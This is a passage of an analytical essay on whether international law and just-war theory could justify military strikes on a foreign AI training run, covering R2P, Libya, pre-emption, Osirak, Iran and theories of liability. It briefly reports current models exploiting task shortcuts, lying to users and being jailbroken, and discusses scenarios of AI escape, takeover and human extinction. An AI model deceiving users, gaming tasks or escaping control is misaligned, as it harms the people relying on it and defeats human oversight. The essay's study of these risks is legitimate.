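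According to Brookings' *The Burma Cyclone and the Responsibility to Protect*, some opponents thought coercion would make the generals less cooperative, and others thought stretching R2P to cover a storm would weaken support for it in the cases it was meant for. The UN's humanitarian chief also opposed forced deliveries. Kouchner later withdrew the proposal as inappropriate where there was no conflict, according to E-International Relations' *Burma and the responsibility to protect*. The Asia Pacific Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Cyclone Nargis* criticized people who misapplied the principle for damaging international agreement on it, especially in Asia. In his report the following year, Ban rejected any extension to HIV/AIDS, climate change or natural disasters, unless member states decided otherwise, because it would stretch R2P "beyond recognition or operational utility".

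An accidental AI catastrophe resembles these excluded calamities much more than the four crimes. Kouchner also had far better evidence than anyone could have about a training run, because people were already dead and homeless, and he was asking only for food and medicine to be let in. Governments that would not force aid on Myanmar after such a disaster are unlikely to approve bombing a data centre over a disputed forecast. They might take more interest in a danger to their own populations, but then their concern would be their own defence, and they would hardly need R2P.

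A narrower argument survived the dispute, which was that a government that deliberately keeps aid from dying people might be committing a crime against humanity. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Cyclone Nargis* (2008) reports that speakers at a public discussion in New York that June disagreed sharply about whether the generals' delays could trigger R2P. If they could, R2P might also cover a government that knowingly refused help while an escaped AI system was killing its citizens, but it would still not cover the training run that had produced the system.

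### Libya and the growth of a mandate

In March 2011 Muammar Gaddafi's army was closing in on the rebel city of Benghazi, and Gaddafi had promised no mercy to anyone who resisted. On 17 March the Security Council authorised force to protect Libyan civilians, with Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstaining. The New Lines Institute essay calls the intervention "more preventive than reactive", because there had been no massacre large enough to justify a rescue by traditional standards. Libya is therefore the best evidence that states may use force under R2P before a mass killing happens. But the Council had evidence of an advancing army and a commander's stated intentions, and a training run offers neither. The killing the Council feared would also have been one of the four crimes.

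The bombing saved Benghazi and then went on for months, until the rebels had overthrown the government and killed Gaddafi. In *Reflections on R2P as a New Normative Settling Point*, Thakur (2024), who was an ICISS commissioner, describes the Council's resolution as a licence and a leash, and reports a wide belief outside the West that NATO used the licence and ignored the leash. Hardeep Singh Puri, then India's representative on the Council, thought any mention of regime change would have put the resolution at risk. Thakur attributes Libya's lawlessness after the war chiefly to the neglect of the country's needs once Gaddafi was gone.

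The mandate grew partly because Gaddafi's government was itself the danger to civilians, so the interveners could always say that civilians would not be safe while it remained in power. A coalition that struck a training run would soon face the same temptation to expand its aims, because the other state would still have its engineers and designs, perhaps a saved checkpoint, and a new reason to hurry. The coalition might then hit chip factories and power stations, demand permanent inspections, and finally try to remove a government that refused them. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty forbids using Protective Actions as a pretext for regime change, but the intervention in Libya helped bring down the government even though the Council had not authorised regime change.

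The effect on later support was uneven. Russia and China refused to cooperate in strong resolutions against the Syrian government, and Thakur expects both to veto anything that might lead to another Libya. An independent commission had judged NATO's war over Kosovo illegal but legitimate. According to Thakur, most developing countries saw Libya the other way round, as a legal operation that lost its legitimacy when NATO exceeded the mandate. Yet the Security Council kept citing R2P, which governments evidently found easier than agreeing on another war. Thakur counts 98 Council resolutions on R2P from 2006 to 2023, 88 of them after 2011. The yearly number reached 14 in 2015 and had fallen to four by 2023.

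### R2P in 2025 and 2026

The United States and Russia both attacked R2P when the General Assembly debated it in July 2025. Inter Press Service's *Does the UN Overstep Its Responsibility to Protect Mandate?* (2025) reports that Russia called it a tool for Western interference in other countries, citing Libya. The American representative called it a dangerous concept that invites selective and politicised action, and said the United States would always act in its own national interest. Ghana spoke of a "crisis of confidence" but wanted to repair the doctrine. The American position matters most for AI because the United States has most of the frontier data centres and has rejected even the narrow version of R2P.

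Most other governments still support R2P. On 6 July 2026, 50 states and two regional organisations spoke for 89 countries in the annual debate, and the overwhelming majority reaffirmed paragraphs 138 and 139, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Summary of the 2026 UN General Assembly Plenary Meeting* (2026). Twenty speakers, representing 68 states, cited Gaza when complaining of double standards. Cuba objected that there are no clear criteria for who decides when R2P applies, according to the United Nations' *Responsibility to Protect Begins at Home, Speakers Tell General Assembly*. Anyone who invoked R2P against an AI project would face the same question.

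AI came up in the debate, and eleven speakers, on behalf of 18 states, warned that new technologies make atrocities easier to incite, plan and commit. South Korea asked the UN for guidance on early warning of atrocities that rely on technology. In the same speech, recorded in the United Nations' *General Assembly* transcript, it also wanted R2P kept to the four crimes. The Secretary-General's report for the debate discussed technology similarly, with particular attention to drones, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Summary of the UN Secretary-General's 2026 Report on R2P* (2026).

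No government appears to have proposed extending R2P to the risk of extinction from AI. Some legal scholars have begun to ask whether international law already obliges states to regulate AI because of that risk. Even if it does, a state's breach of that duty would not by itself entitle other states to attack it.

The closest precedent for extending the responsibility to protect concerns weapons of mass destruction. Feinstein and Slaughter (2004), in *A Duty to Prevent*, argued that the duty to prevent humanitarian disasters extends to grave security threats, such as terrorists and "rogue states" with these weapons, and that states may have to override another state's sovereignty to fulfil it. Slaughter, in *The duty to prevent*, gave the Security Council specifically a duty to stop undemocratic regimes from acquiring and using such weapons. If governments applied the same rule to AI, it would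 expose China to intervention and exempt the United States. That makes sense if the fear is that a dictator will misuse a powerful model, but makes little sense if the fear is that nobody will control the model, since a model licensed by the United States would be no easier to control.

Evans and Sahnoun had already resisted this kind of extension. In Crisis Group's *The Responsibility to Protect* (2002), they separated R2P from the argument over pre-emptive war against countries acquiring weapons of mass destruction, because that argument was about self-defence and R2P was about protecting other peoples. Evans raised the same objection to the duty to prevent in *Uneasy Bedfellows* (2004). Extinction risk blurs the distinction because it threatens the attacker's own people too. But an attacker would gain little by adding R2P to its case. Other governments, including those that host the developers,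 would first have to widen the doctrine, while the Charter already recognises a right of self-defence.

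## Harm that has not happened yet

A state that claims self-defence against a training run has not been attacked, so it has to explain what it is defending itself from. Any deaths would come later, from the finished model or a successor, and might never come. If other governments wait for proof, they may get it only when the system can no longer be stopped, but acting early may start a war over a catastrophe that would never have happened.

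### Pre-emption, prevention and the *Caroline*

McMahan points out in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* that nobody can defend himself against harm he has already suffered, so even a soldier firing at an advancing army is trying to prevent future harm. Writers on war still distinguish pre-emption from prevention. The Oxford philosopher David Rodin told Gildea, in the podcast episode *What Counts as a War of Self-Defence?*, that pre-emption is like stopping a fist that is about to come down. A preventive attack comes before the other side has begun to strike, however good the reasons for thinking that it will.

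The standard legal formula for pre-emption comes from a dispute over a raid in 1837. During a rebellion in Upper Canada, American sympathisers used the steamboat *Caroline* to supply rebels on Navy Island, in the Niagara River. Canadian militiamen crossed the border at night, drove off the crew, set the ship on fire and sent it over Niagara Falls. One American died. Britain said it had acted in self-defence. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, answered that Britain would have to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that the raiders had done nothing unreasonable or excessive.

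The raid is a useful precedent for AI in one respect. The American government was officially neutral, and the danger to Canada came from private people with their own ship, much as the danger from a training run would usually come from a company. But those people were supplying a rebellion that had already begun. A training run also lasts for weeks or months, and a government planning to bomb one would spend much of that time deliberating, so it could hardly claim it had no time to.

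Lawyers disagree about whether the UN Charter left even Webster's narrow right intact. Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, quotes both sides. Yoram Dinstein thinks Article 51, which preserves self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", excludes any preventive use of force. Thomas Franck thinks it absurd to read the Charter as requiring states to wait for a first and perhaps decisive strike. Leys assumes that some anticipatory self-defence is lawful and uses Webster's formula as the standard. Lawyers disagree much less about prevention, which McMahan describes as uncontroversially illegal, though he considers its morality an open question.

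### The test of sufficient threat

Walzer thinks Webster's formula permits little more than a reflex, like throwing up one's arms at the last moment. Governments that fear an attack often have days or weeks to decide whether to strike first, and he thinks some of them may do so. His standard is "sufficient threat". A state may strike first if its enemy has shown a manifest intent to injure it, if the enemy's active preparations have made that intent a positive danger, and if waiting, or doing anything other than fighting, would greatly magnify the risk.

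Walzer's example is the Six Day War of 1967. In mid-May Egypt began massing troops in the Sinai and expelled the UN force there. On 22 May President Nasser closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping, and a week later he announced that if war came, Egypt's goal would be the destruction of Israel. Jordan, Syria and Iraq joined Egypt in an alliance. Israel attacked on 5 June. Walzer thinks it unlikely that Egypt meant to start the war itself, but still calls the strike a clear case of legitimate anticipation. Egypt could keep its regular soldiers on the border indefinitely, while Israel relied on reservists who could not stay in uniform for long, so waiting would have left Israel open to attack at any time.

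On this test, a political leader's ranting does not count as a threat. Walzer does not count an ordinary arms race either, unless a state breaks a limit that both sides have accepted, formally or tacitly. A neighbour's growing strength is also not enough. Britain and its allies fought the War of the Spanish Succession partly to stop France from gaining too much power through a family claim to the Spanish throne, and Walzer uses it as a warning against preventive war. In such a war, he writes, a state kills soldiers who may have been doing nothing threatening.

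### A developer who means no harm

If a developer means no harm, neither it nor the government that licensed the run has shown a manifest intent to injure. Walzer holds that "I can only be threatened by someone who is threatening me", and he expressly excludes natural disasters. An AI accident differs somewhat from a natural disaster because people choose to build the system, but nobody intends to injure anyone. The model might come to pursue harmful aims that its makers never chose. However, those would hardly be the aims of a state, and outsiders may have no evidence of them before training has finished.

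A training run is active, and developers spend enormous sums on it, but this part of the test requires preparation that makes a hostile intent dangerous. Without such intent, this part is not met either. A broader version could cover the active creation of any grave danger, whatever the purpose. A training run might then qualify, but so might a badly managed nuclear reactor near a border, and few people think neighbouring states would be justified in bombing it.

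Waiting could still magnify the risk, even if everyone means well. If the finished model could copy itself to computers around the world, a strike on one data centre after training would come too late. But Walzer also asks whether anything short of fighting would work, so a government that has never asked to inspect the project cannot yet claim to meet even this part of the test.

Suppose a hostile government announces that it will use its next model to disable its neighbours' defences and seize their territory, and the training run is nearly finished. This is close to Egypt's conduct in 1967, because the government has shown its intent and is actively preparing to carry it out, and its neighbours may soon be unable to resist. If a government only wants to stay ahead of its rivals, however, its training run is part of the ordinary arms race. A treaty limit on training would change this a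 little, because a secret run above the limit could count as a sign of hostility, but only if the government had accepted the limit.

### The last chance to act

People who favour a halt can reply that imminence matters only because it usually marks the last moment when defence is possible. If nobody could stop a finished superintelligence, that moment would come before the system had attacked anyone, and perhaps before its makers had finished training it. On this view, a threat is imminent when the chance to avert it is about to pass, even if the harm is years away. Franck's objection to waiting for a decisive first strike is then even stronger, because nobody would be left to strike back after this one.

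McMahan gives a case that supports the reply. A patient knows that in about a week an illness will completely paralyse him for a time. An old enemy announces that he will kill the patient during the paralysis, and the patient finds the enemy's diary, which sets out the plan in detail. The police believe the enemy rather than the patient, and only one hospital has the equipment to keep the patient alive. If he has no other way to protect himself, it seems he may kill the enemy now, although no attack is imminent. The law normally forbids such killing partly because the police are supposed to make it unnecessary, but states have no police to protect them.

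Rodin's example is closer to AI. Someone pulls a lever that starts a machine, which will kill its victim a year later. If the victim's only chance to stop the machine comes at the start of that year, Rodin thinks the victim may use proportionate force then. On this comparison, starting a training run that will end in an unstoppable, lethal system corresponds to pulling the lever.

These examples show that a threat can be distant and still justify force. But both victims know what is coming, and nobody knows that about a training run. McMahan explains that the imminence of an attack matters largely as evidence, since people who are about to attack usually do so. A government that acts before there is an attack to observe needs other evidence, like the diary, which should be about as good as evidence of an imminent attack.

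Vergara argues in *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention* that certainty, rather than closeness in time, should separate pre-emption from prevention. He compares a state facing a 5% chance of attack in three days with one facing a 95% chance of attack in ten years, where each must strike now or lose the advantage. It seems wrong for the first state to strike and reasonable for the second. A one in ten chance of extinction at an unknown date is much more like the first case, but it lacks even that threat's imminence. Extinction would be a far greater loss, and whether that can make up for the low odds is a question of proportionality. Vergara concludes that uncertain threats do not justify war.

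The reply also assumes that someone can tell when the opportunity to act is closing. It might close when the run starts, when it ends, when the developer first uses the model for AI research, or when a copy leaks. The fatal run might also be several models away. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the training limit in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, and its weights are public, but it has not caused human extinction. A government that treated every record-breaking run as the last chance would have to keep bombing data centres, and every attack before the first dangerous run would be a mistake.

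### Wrongful acts and the danger of a general rule

Rodin argues that people start with equal rights not to be harmed, and that one person gains a right to use force against another only after the other has taken a wrongful step. The fact that someone will attack in future is not enough. Rodin imagines a man who has been having an affair and sees his lover's jealous husband looking through papers that include a revealing letter. Even if the man knows that the husband will find the letter and try to kill him, he may not kill the husband first, because the husband has so far only looked through some papers.

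A company that is still designing its next model resembles the husband. Starting the run might be wrongful, even if the company wishes everyone well. Someone who points a revolver with one loaded chamber in ten at a stranger and pulls the trigger has wronged the stranger whether or not the gun fires, and passers-by may stop him. A training run that exposed everybody to the same risk would be far worse, and almost none of them would have agreed to it. Rodin's condition therefore does not rule out a halt. But the developer can usually still test the model, restrict it or delete it after training, so whether the run leads to harm usually depends on further choices. The comparison with the lever works best if the system could escape during training, or if the developer has already committed to using the model whatever the tests show.

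Luban would be harder to persuade. In *Preventive War*, a 2004 essay whose central sections later appeared in Russian, Luban (2016) asks which general rule would have the best consequences. He rejects a broad permission for preventive war because it would justify too many wars, and defends a narrower one directed at rogue states. He also requires that the gravity of the threat come from the deliberate actions of the state under attack. Because this condition is meant to keep wars rare, it is better read as excluding unintended disasters, although one could argue that even an accident would qualify because training a model is deliberate. The largest sites are also American, and it would be odd to call the United States a rogue state for licensing a company's experiment.

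Shue (2005), in *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*, thinks Luban underrates a danger that the economist Thomas Schelling identified during the Cold War. When states generally do not strike first, each can safely wait, which makes the other safer too. Once preventive attack becomes acceptable, each has to fear that the other will attack out of fear, and so has a reason to attack first. If Washington and Beijing both accepted the last-chance argument, each would know that its data centres might become targets as a run neared completion. Each would then have good reason to hide and hurry its runs, or to attack the other's missiles before they could reach its data centres.

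Shue allows an exception for terrorists who are determined to kill no matter what anyone else does, because threats do not make them more dangerous. Although a superintelligence might be equally indifferent to threats, the bombs would fall on the state hosting it, which would respond as states ordinarily do.

Rodin raises a related problem he calls the conspiracy paradox. Some defenders of preventive war argue that hostile intention combined with active preparation is already a wrong. But a state that publishes a doctrine of preventive war and plans for it also meets both conditions, so by the same reasoning its enemy may attack first. The paradox is especially awkward for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, because a state that threatens to sabotage its rivals' data centres comes closer to manifest intent and active preparation than a developer who only wants to sell a better model. Its defenders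 could reply that the threat is conditional and aims at a just result. Rodin doubts that such replies help much, because when two states fear each other, both can usually make the same claims.

### Osirak and Iran

States have already had to judge the argument that a dangerous technology must be stopped before it is too late. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built nuclear reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. Israel said that Iraq meant to use the reactor to make bombs, and that it had to attack before the reactor was running because bombing it later would spread radioactive material over the city.

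The UN Security Council rejected this on 19 June, when it unanimously adopted Resolution 487. It strongly condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. It noted that Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted international inspections, and called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to inspectors. The United States voted in favour, but its ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said that it objected only because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means, which left room for an American government to support a similar strike later.

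There was no such agreement in June 2025. When Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, the G7 leaders affirmed Israel's right to defend itself, while Russia and China condemned the attack. After American aircraft joined in, French president Emmanuel Macron said he shared the aim of keeping Iran from getting a nuclear weapon but that the strikes had no legal basis. The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence with Israel. The Council did not condemn either country, but this proves little, since the United States could have vetoed any resolution condemning them.

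In 2026 the United States went to war with Iran again. Rodin told Gildea that President Trump's case for this war was also preventive, and that it was hard to tell whether the aim was to change the regime or to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons. In his view, force would have been justified only with evidence that Iran had such weapons or was very close to having them, and was very likely to use them. He said no such evidence existed, and that an earlier agreement with inspections had been a less harmful way to limit the programme.

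These cases suggest that some Western governments now tolerate preventive strikes on a nuclear programme if they already regard its owner as an enemy. A state that bombed a foreign AI developer could expect less sympathy. Iran had enriched more than 400 kilograms of uranium to 60%, which is close to weapons grade and hard to explain by civilian needs, whereas a large training run has obvious civilian uses. Physicists know roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needs, but nobody knows how much computation makes a model dangerous. Iran had also accepted treaty obligations that inspectors could check, and no comparable treaty covers AI.

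One difference between nuclear weapons and AI supports acting earlier against AI. After a government builds a nuclear weapon, somebody still has to decide to use it, and other states can deter that decision. Rodin would let a state strike only once the other side had begun the steps that lead to a launch. An AI system that escaped its makers' control might cause harm without any such warning, and without a decision by its makers that other states could deter. This makes stopping a training run more urgent only if the run is likely to produce such a system.

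### Armed attack and Article 51

International law places few limits on building up military power in peacetime. Lubin, in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, finds that the UN Charter's rules do little to govern the development of new weapons, including military AI. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice likewise found that no general rule limits a state's armaments unless the state has accepted it. Lubin regrets this gap because mistakes that engineers make in peacetime can later kill civilians, and he wants international law to cover preparation for war. Such rules would give states more duties in peacetime, but would not in themselves permit anyone to bomb a state that neglected those duties.

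China has said that it aims to become the leading AI power by 2030. Writing for the Lieber Institute, Corn and Jensen conclude that China's AI development gives the United States no right to use force in self-defence. This seems right for research whose worst result, from Washington's point of view, is a stronger China. A looser definition of imminence would not change the conclusion, because China is not about to attack anyone by training a model.

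It is doubtful that an accident can be an armed attack, even if an uncontrolled system might kill far more people than any army. In Oil Platforms (2003), the International Court of Justice gave weight to whether Iran had aimed its missiles and mines specifically at the United States. Lawyers dispute how much intention matters, but a state that licenses a risky experiment on its own territory has not aimed it at anyone.

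The appeal to Article 51 in the draft treaty's Article XII is therefore weak. Scher and colleagues cite the scale and speed of the danger, which are good reasons to think a state might need to act quickly, but a government that invokes Article 51 must first show that it faces an armed attack. Even on Franck's generous reading, a state may strike first only to avoid such an attack. The parties could agree among themselves to treat a forbidden training run as an armed attack, but they could not impose that definition on a state that had refused to sign. Under Article 103 of the Charter, obligations under the Charter also prevail over those in any other treaty.

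Another legal plea, necessity, fits an accident better because it does not require an attacker. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state may sometimes plead necessity if breaking a rule was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. In 1967 Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker that had run aground off Cornwall outside British waters, to burn the oil still on board, and no state protested. In a 1997 dispute over dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice accepted that a distant peril can be imminent if it is certain and inevitable. Necessity is the closest legal equivalent to the last-chance argument, but a one in ten chance is neither certain nor inevitable. Necessity also does not excuse a breach of the most fundamental rules, which most lawyers take to include the ban on aggression.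 Bombing a working data centre in another country would also be very different from bombing an abandoned wreck.

### What the evidence says about the danger

A government relying on any of these arguments would need to know how likely a catastrophe was. Expert estimates vary widely. Besides the 10% chance of extinction that many experts accept, Scher and colleagues report several higher figures. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio spoke in 2023 of a 20% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has given a 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation. Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic. Most respondents to the 2023 survey of AI researchers, however, put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10%.

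Some of these figures are for extinction and others for a broader catastrophe. All are judgements rather than measured frequencies, since nobody has built a superintelligence. Most importantly, none is for a particular training run. Someone who gives AI as a whole a 10% chance of killing everyone may think that next month's run at one company carries almost no risk. To justify a strike, a government needs an estimate of the risk from the particular run, and no survey provides one.

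Scher and colleagues cite more specific evidence from studies of existing models, whose misbehaviour is well documented both in the laboratory and in ordinary use. These models, especially those that reason through a problem before answering, tend to exploit unintended shortcuts in their tasks and lie to their users, despite their developers' best efforts. Users can also fairly easily get frontier models to produce outputs that the developers try to prevent.

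Scher and colleagues conclude from this record that present training methods do not produce systems that people could trust not to disempower humanity if the systems were able to. The record does support the view that developers do not fully control their models. But a model that cheats on a task or lies to a user is far from being able to kill everyone, and such behaviour would be a poor reason to bomb a data centre.

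Better evidence might come too late, although the usual advice would be to wait for it. Scher and colleagues expect much harder control problems to appear only in far more capable systems, when humanity could no longer recover from a failure. Researchers can sometimes link parts of a model to particular inputs, but they don't understand most of its inner workings. If Scher and colleagues are right, the limited harm done by existing models offers little reassurance about the next run, which is meant to produce a more capable model.

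### How much outsiders can detect

A government would also need to know that a dangerous run was taking place. Frontier training requires thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which makes it easier to find than most research. Scher and colleagues propose that states combine supply-chain records, electricity use, intelligence, inspections and whistleblower reports to locate the chips, and check whether people are using them to train new models or run existing ones. They expect inspectors to need continuous physical access until engineers develop reliable, tamper-resistant monitoring inside the chips. A rival that distrusted the inspectors or had secrets to protect would be unlikely to allow such access without an agreement.

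Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, compares the problem with the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States and the Soviet Union had to settle how many sites inspectors could visit each year. The Soviet Union offered three and the United States wanted seven, and each figure was a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which required intrusive inspection. Daley warns that closer monitoring of AI would likewise reveal valuable secrets, and that limits on what inspectors may see would leave more doubt.

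Even with perfect monitoring of the chips, outsiders would learn only how much computation a run had used, which is a poor guide to what the model will do. According to Scher and colleagues, nobody, including a model's developers, can say with any certainty how it will behave in situations unlike its training. A foreign intelligence service that stole the plans for a run would have the same difficulty.

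Rodin thinks good intelligence can be very important in preventing mistaken wars. In 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the Security Council about Iraqi weapons programmes using intelligence that turned out to be badly wrong, and a preventive war followed. Inspectors could eventually find out whether Iraq had the weapons. But if a state destroyed a training run and no catastrophe followed, people might never learn whether the run would have caused one.

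The most useful evidence would come from inside the project. A whistleblower might leak test results showing that an earlier model had repeatedly tried to escape and harm people. Leaked messages might also show that managers accepted that its successor would probably succeed and ordered the run to continue. Outsiders would then have something like the diary in McMahan's example, showing a wrongful choice by identifiable people.

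## Harm with many causes and many victims

In 1971, outsiders knew which army was killing the Bengalis. In an AI catastrophe, it might be unclear who was causing the harm, who the victims were and when the harm was done. Leaked messages might show which managers ordered a dangerous training run, but those managers might have caused only part of the eventual harm.

The causes of a disaster may be spread across many organisations. Several developers train similar models and build on one another's published methods. They buy chips from the same few suppliers, their users' fees help pay for the next run, and governments allow all of this. Perhaps none of them does enough alone to cause the disaster, in which case an attacker would have trouble saying whom it may attack.

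The victims may be everyone, including people not yet born, so a rescuer would have no particular group to consult. Extinction would also prevent later generations from existing, and philosophers disagree about whether that wrongs anyone. A government that claims self-defence doesn't need to settle this question, because everyone now alive would die too.

The harm may also have no clear date. A system might become dangerous during training, on release, or only after people have come to depend on it over several years.

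Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a future that combines all three problems. Companies hand their correspondence to language models, robots take over most work and gain legal rights, and people become a small minority of consumers and voters. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food, and most people starve. Nobody in the story wants to kill humanity, and no single data centre is the cause. In another story, a robotics company at war with governments releases lethal pathogens after making a vaccine for its own staff, so the culprit is obvious. A training run that produces an uncontrollable system falls between these two cases, because it has one owner and an identifiable location, even though its methods came from many places.

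### Three accounts of liability

Philosophers decide who may be attacked by asking who is liable. McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, calls a person liable to be killed if he has acted in such a way that killing him would not wrong him. Liability differs from desert, which would give a reason to kill him even when nobody needs to die.

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson holds that a person loses the right not to be killed if he will otherwise violate someone else's right to life, even if he has done nothing. If a villain pushes a fat man off a cliff and he is about to crush a woman below, she may kill him to save herself. McMahan objects that the falling man can no more violate a right than a falling boulder can. A stricter view requires culpability, so only people who threaten others through malice, recklessness or negligence are liable to be killed.

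McMahan's own account lies between these two. A person is liable if his objectively unjustified action makes him morally responsible for a threat of harm to people who are not liable to it and have not consented to it. His example is a conscientious driver who maintains his car and drives carefully. Through freak bad luck, the car goes out of control and will kill a pedestrian unless she blows it up. The driver is not to blame, but McMahan thinks he is liable because he chose to set a dangerous object moving for his own purposes, knowing that this carried a tiny risk to others. The pedestrian could also have avoided the accident by staying at home, but she had imposed no comparable risk on him. McMahan admits that this difference is slight. The driver is liable to less harm than a culpable driver would be, so if the pedestrian could save herself by accepting a minor injury and inflicting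 another on him, she might have to do that instead of killing him.

*The Moral Responsibility Account of Liability to Defensive Killing* (Otsuka 2013) describes a similar view, on which a person is liable to defensive killing if and only if he is responsible for the threat, even if he is blameless.

Critics find this basis for killing someone too weak. Much of ordinary life puts others at risk, and someone who goes out without knowing they have the flu may infect a person who dies of it. It also seems harsh to treat an ambulance driver on the way to an accident like someone driving to the shops. McMahan replies that neither driver is justified in doing what will in fact kill a pedestrian, and that no clear line separates good reasons for driving from ordinary ones. A harder objection is that many civilians contribute a little to their country's unjust war, for example by paying taxes. If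 slight responsibility is enough to make someone liable to attack, a great many civilians are liable, and if it isn't, many soldiers are not liable either. McMahan concedes that most people have only weak intuitions about the driver, so the example cannot settle the matter.

### Developers, officials and staff

A private developer easily meets most of McMahan's conditions. Many experts have warned that frontier AI could be catastrophic, so the developer's managers know that they are imposing a far larger risk than a driver does. Training the model carefully would reduce their liability but not remove it. If they hoped to cure diseases, they would be in the same position as the ambulance driver.

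Causation is the difficult condition. On McMahan's account, a person is liable only if they are causally responsible for a real threat; imposing a risk is not enough. The developers' liability therefore depends on whether their run would have led to disaster, which nobody knows. Even if the chance were one in ten, nine out of ten strikes on such runs would hit people who were threatening nobody.

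McMahan considers a villain who pulls the trigger of a gun that both he and his victim wrongly believe is loaded. McMahan is inclined to think the villain is still liable because he is trying to commit murder, though killing him might be excusable rather than justified. Well-meaning developers are not trying to kill anyone, so it is harder to hold them liable if their model is harmless. Some philosophers judge an act by what the agent reasonably believed, so they could accept that good evidence justified a strike that later proved unnecessary. Under McMahan's objective standard, the attacker would have at most an excuse.

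McMahan does not require that a person be the immediate cause of a threat to be liable, so the official who licenses the run may be liable despite not training anything. He imagines an official whose bad legal arguments allow interrogators to torture suspects. If an innocent suspect could avoid torture only by harming that official, doing so would not wrong the official, provided the harm was proportionate. But a murderer's mother is not liable for having given birth to him, because having a child does not cause the child's later crimes in the right way. An official who dismissed clear warnings and wrote a specious defence of the licence resembles the official in the torture case. A legislator whose country has never regulated AI resembles that official less clearly.

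People also do not automatically share their government's fault. In a reply to critics, McMahan insists that the people a just war is fought against must be liable because of specific wrongs they are responsible for, not merely because attacking them would make the world safer.

This matters most for the people inside the building. A researcher who designs the run knows roughly what it may produce, but a technician who replaces broken drives may not know which customer is using the machines. In McMahan's closest case, a villain has secretly wired a man's phone to a bomb. The man is about to press "send", which will kill someone, but he could not have foreseen this, so he is not responsible and not liable. The technician's position is similar, unless he has learned what the machines are for and has good reason to think that use is dangerous. Guards, electricians and cleaners will mostly have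 even less responsibility.

People who are not liable to attack may also resist. McMahan argues that civilians living beside a military target may shoot down a bomber that is about to kill them as a side effect, even if the bombing is justified. He also argues that the pilot may fire on them first. An attacker could therefore be justified in striking a data centre while its guards were entitled to fight back.

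Chip suppliers and users are further removed. A supplier may know that some of its chips will go into frontier runs, but it also sells to hospitals and universities. A user's monthly fee contributes almost nothing to any one run. An account of liability broad enough to cover users would probably also cover millions of people in the attacking country, since they use the same models.

### An attacker with projects of its own

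The states best able to stop a foreign training run are mostly those with large AI projects of their own. It seems hypocritical for one of them to bomb another for taking the same risk, but hypocrisy does not by itself remove a right of self-defence. In a variant of McMahan's example, the runaway car threatens another driver. Both drivers chose to put others at risk by driving, but only one car is out of control, and most people think the threatened driver may defend himself.

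Nobody can see which AI training run is out of control. If the evidence against two governments' runs is equally strong, each government has the same case for bombing the other, and neither has a special claim to strike first.

A government with its own project also has a peaceful way to reduce the danger. Suppose two runs each have a 10% chance of causing extinction and the chances are independent. The combined risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. The government could cut this to 10% either by bombing the rival's data centre or by stopping its own run. If it bombs the rival and continues its own run, it is treating the remaining 10% risk as acceptable, so it has to explain why the same risk from the rival justified a war.

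The answer changes if one project is much more dangerous. If the rival's run carries a 30% risk and the attacker's own carries 2%, stopping only the attacker's run would reduce the total risk from about 31% to 30%, while stopping only the rival's would reduce it to 2%. The attacker's own project would then matter less. But the attacker would need evidence of the difference that outsiders could accept, and every government has reason to think its own developers are the careful ones.

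### Eckersley's case for ecological intervention

Environmental damage is the closest comparison that writers on intervention have worked out in any detail, because pollution also crosses borders, often has many sources, and usually comes from people who mean no harm. The commission that proposed R2P accepted the use of force in overwhelming environmental catastrophes. Eckersley makes a fuller case in *Ecological Intervention* (2007). She thinks the case is strongest when states act together against an emergency with major effects across borders, such as a threatened Chernobyl-style meltdown, and she regards such action as ecological self-defence.

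Her other cases are weaker by her own account. When "ecocide", the massive and wilful or reckless destruction of nature, also involves serious human rights abuses, intervention against it has the same precarious status as humanitarian intervention. One example is Iraq's assault on its southern marshes, where about 250,000 Marsh Arabs lived in 1991 and about 20,000 in 2003. Sending soldiers to save a species, such as the mountain gorilla, has some support in environmental philosophy but conflicts with states' rights over their territory.

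Humphrey (2007) criticizes even the reactor case in *On Not Being Green about Ecological Intervention*. He points out that an attack on a state with a large part of the old Soviet arsenal could escalate. He also cites a later study that found no rise in European cancer rates clearly due to Chernobyl, apart from thyroid cancer in the most contaminated regions. An intervening state might have started a war to prevent harm abroad that turned out smaller than feared.

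In *Some Worries about Ecological-Humanitarian Intervention and Ecological Defense*, Woods (2007) makes an objection to Eckersley's ecological defence that applies almost word for word to AI. Walzer's test for striking first requires a manifest intent to injure, and most polluters have none. Ecological defence would therefore target the unintended results of other people's activities, and Woods compares it to the preventive case for invading Iraq in 2003. Woods thinks harmful pollution calls for police and courts rather than armies.

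The case for military defence applies less well to climate change than to a failing reactor, because nearly every country contributes to climate change. Humphrey observes that the gravest environmental problems are mostly long-term, have many causes, and come from the countries least vulnerable to attack. He asks why, if threatened states may defend themselves by force, the Maldives and Bangladesh may not use proxies to attack power stations in the rich countries whose emissions endanger them. He calls this fanciful, but thinks that anyone who offers states a new excuse for war has to consider what else it would permit. The same question arises if a poor country believes an American training run may kill its people, and it can afford saboteurs but not an air force.

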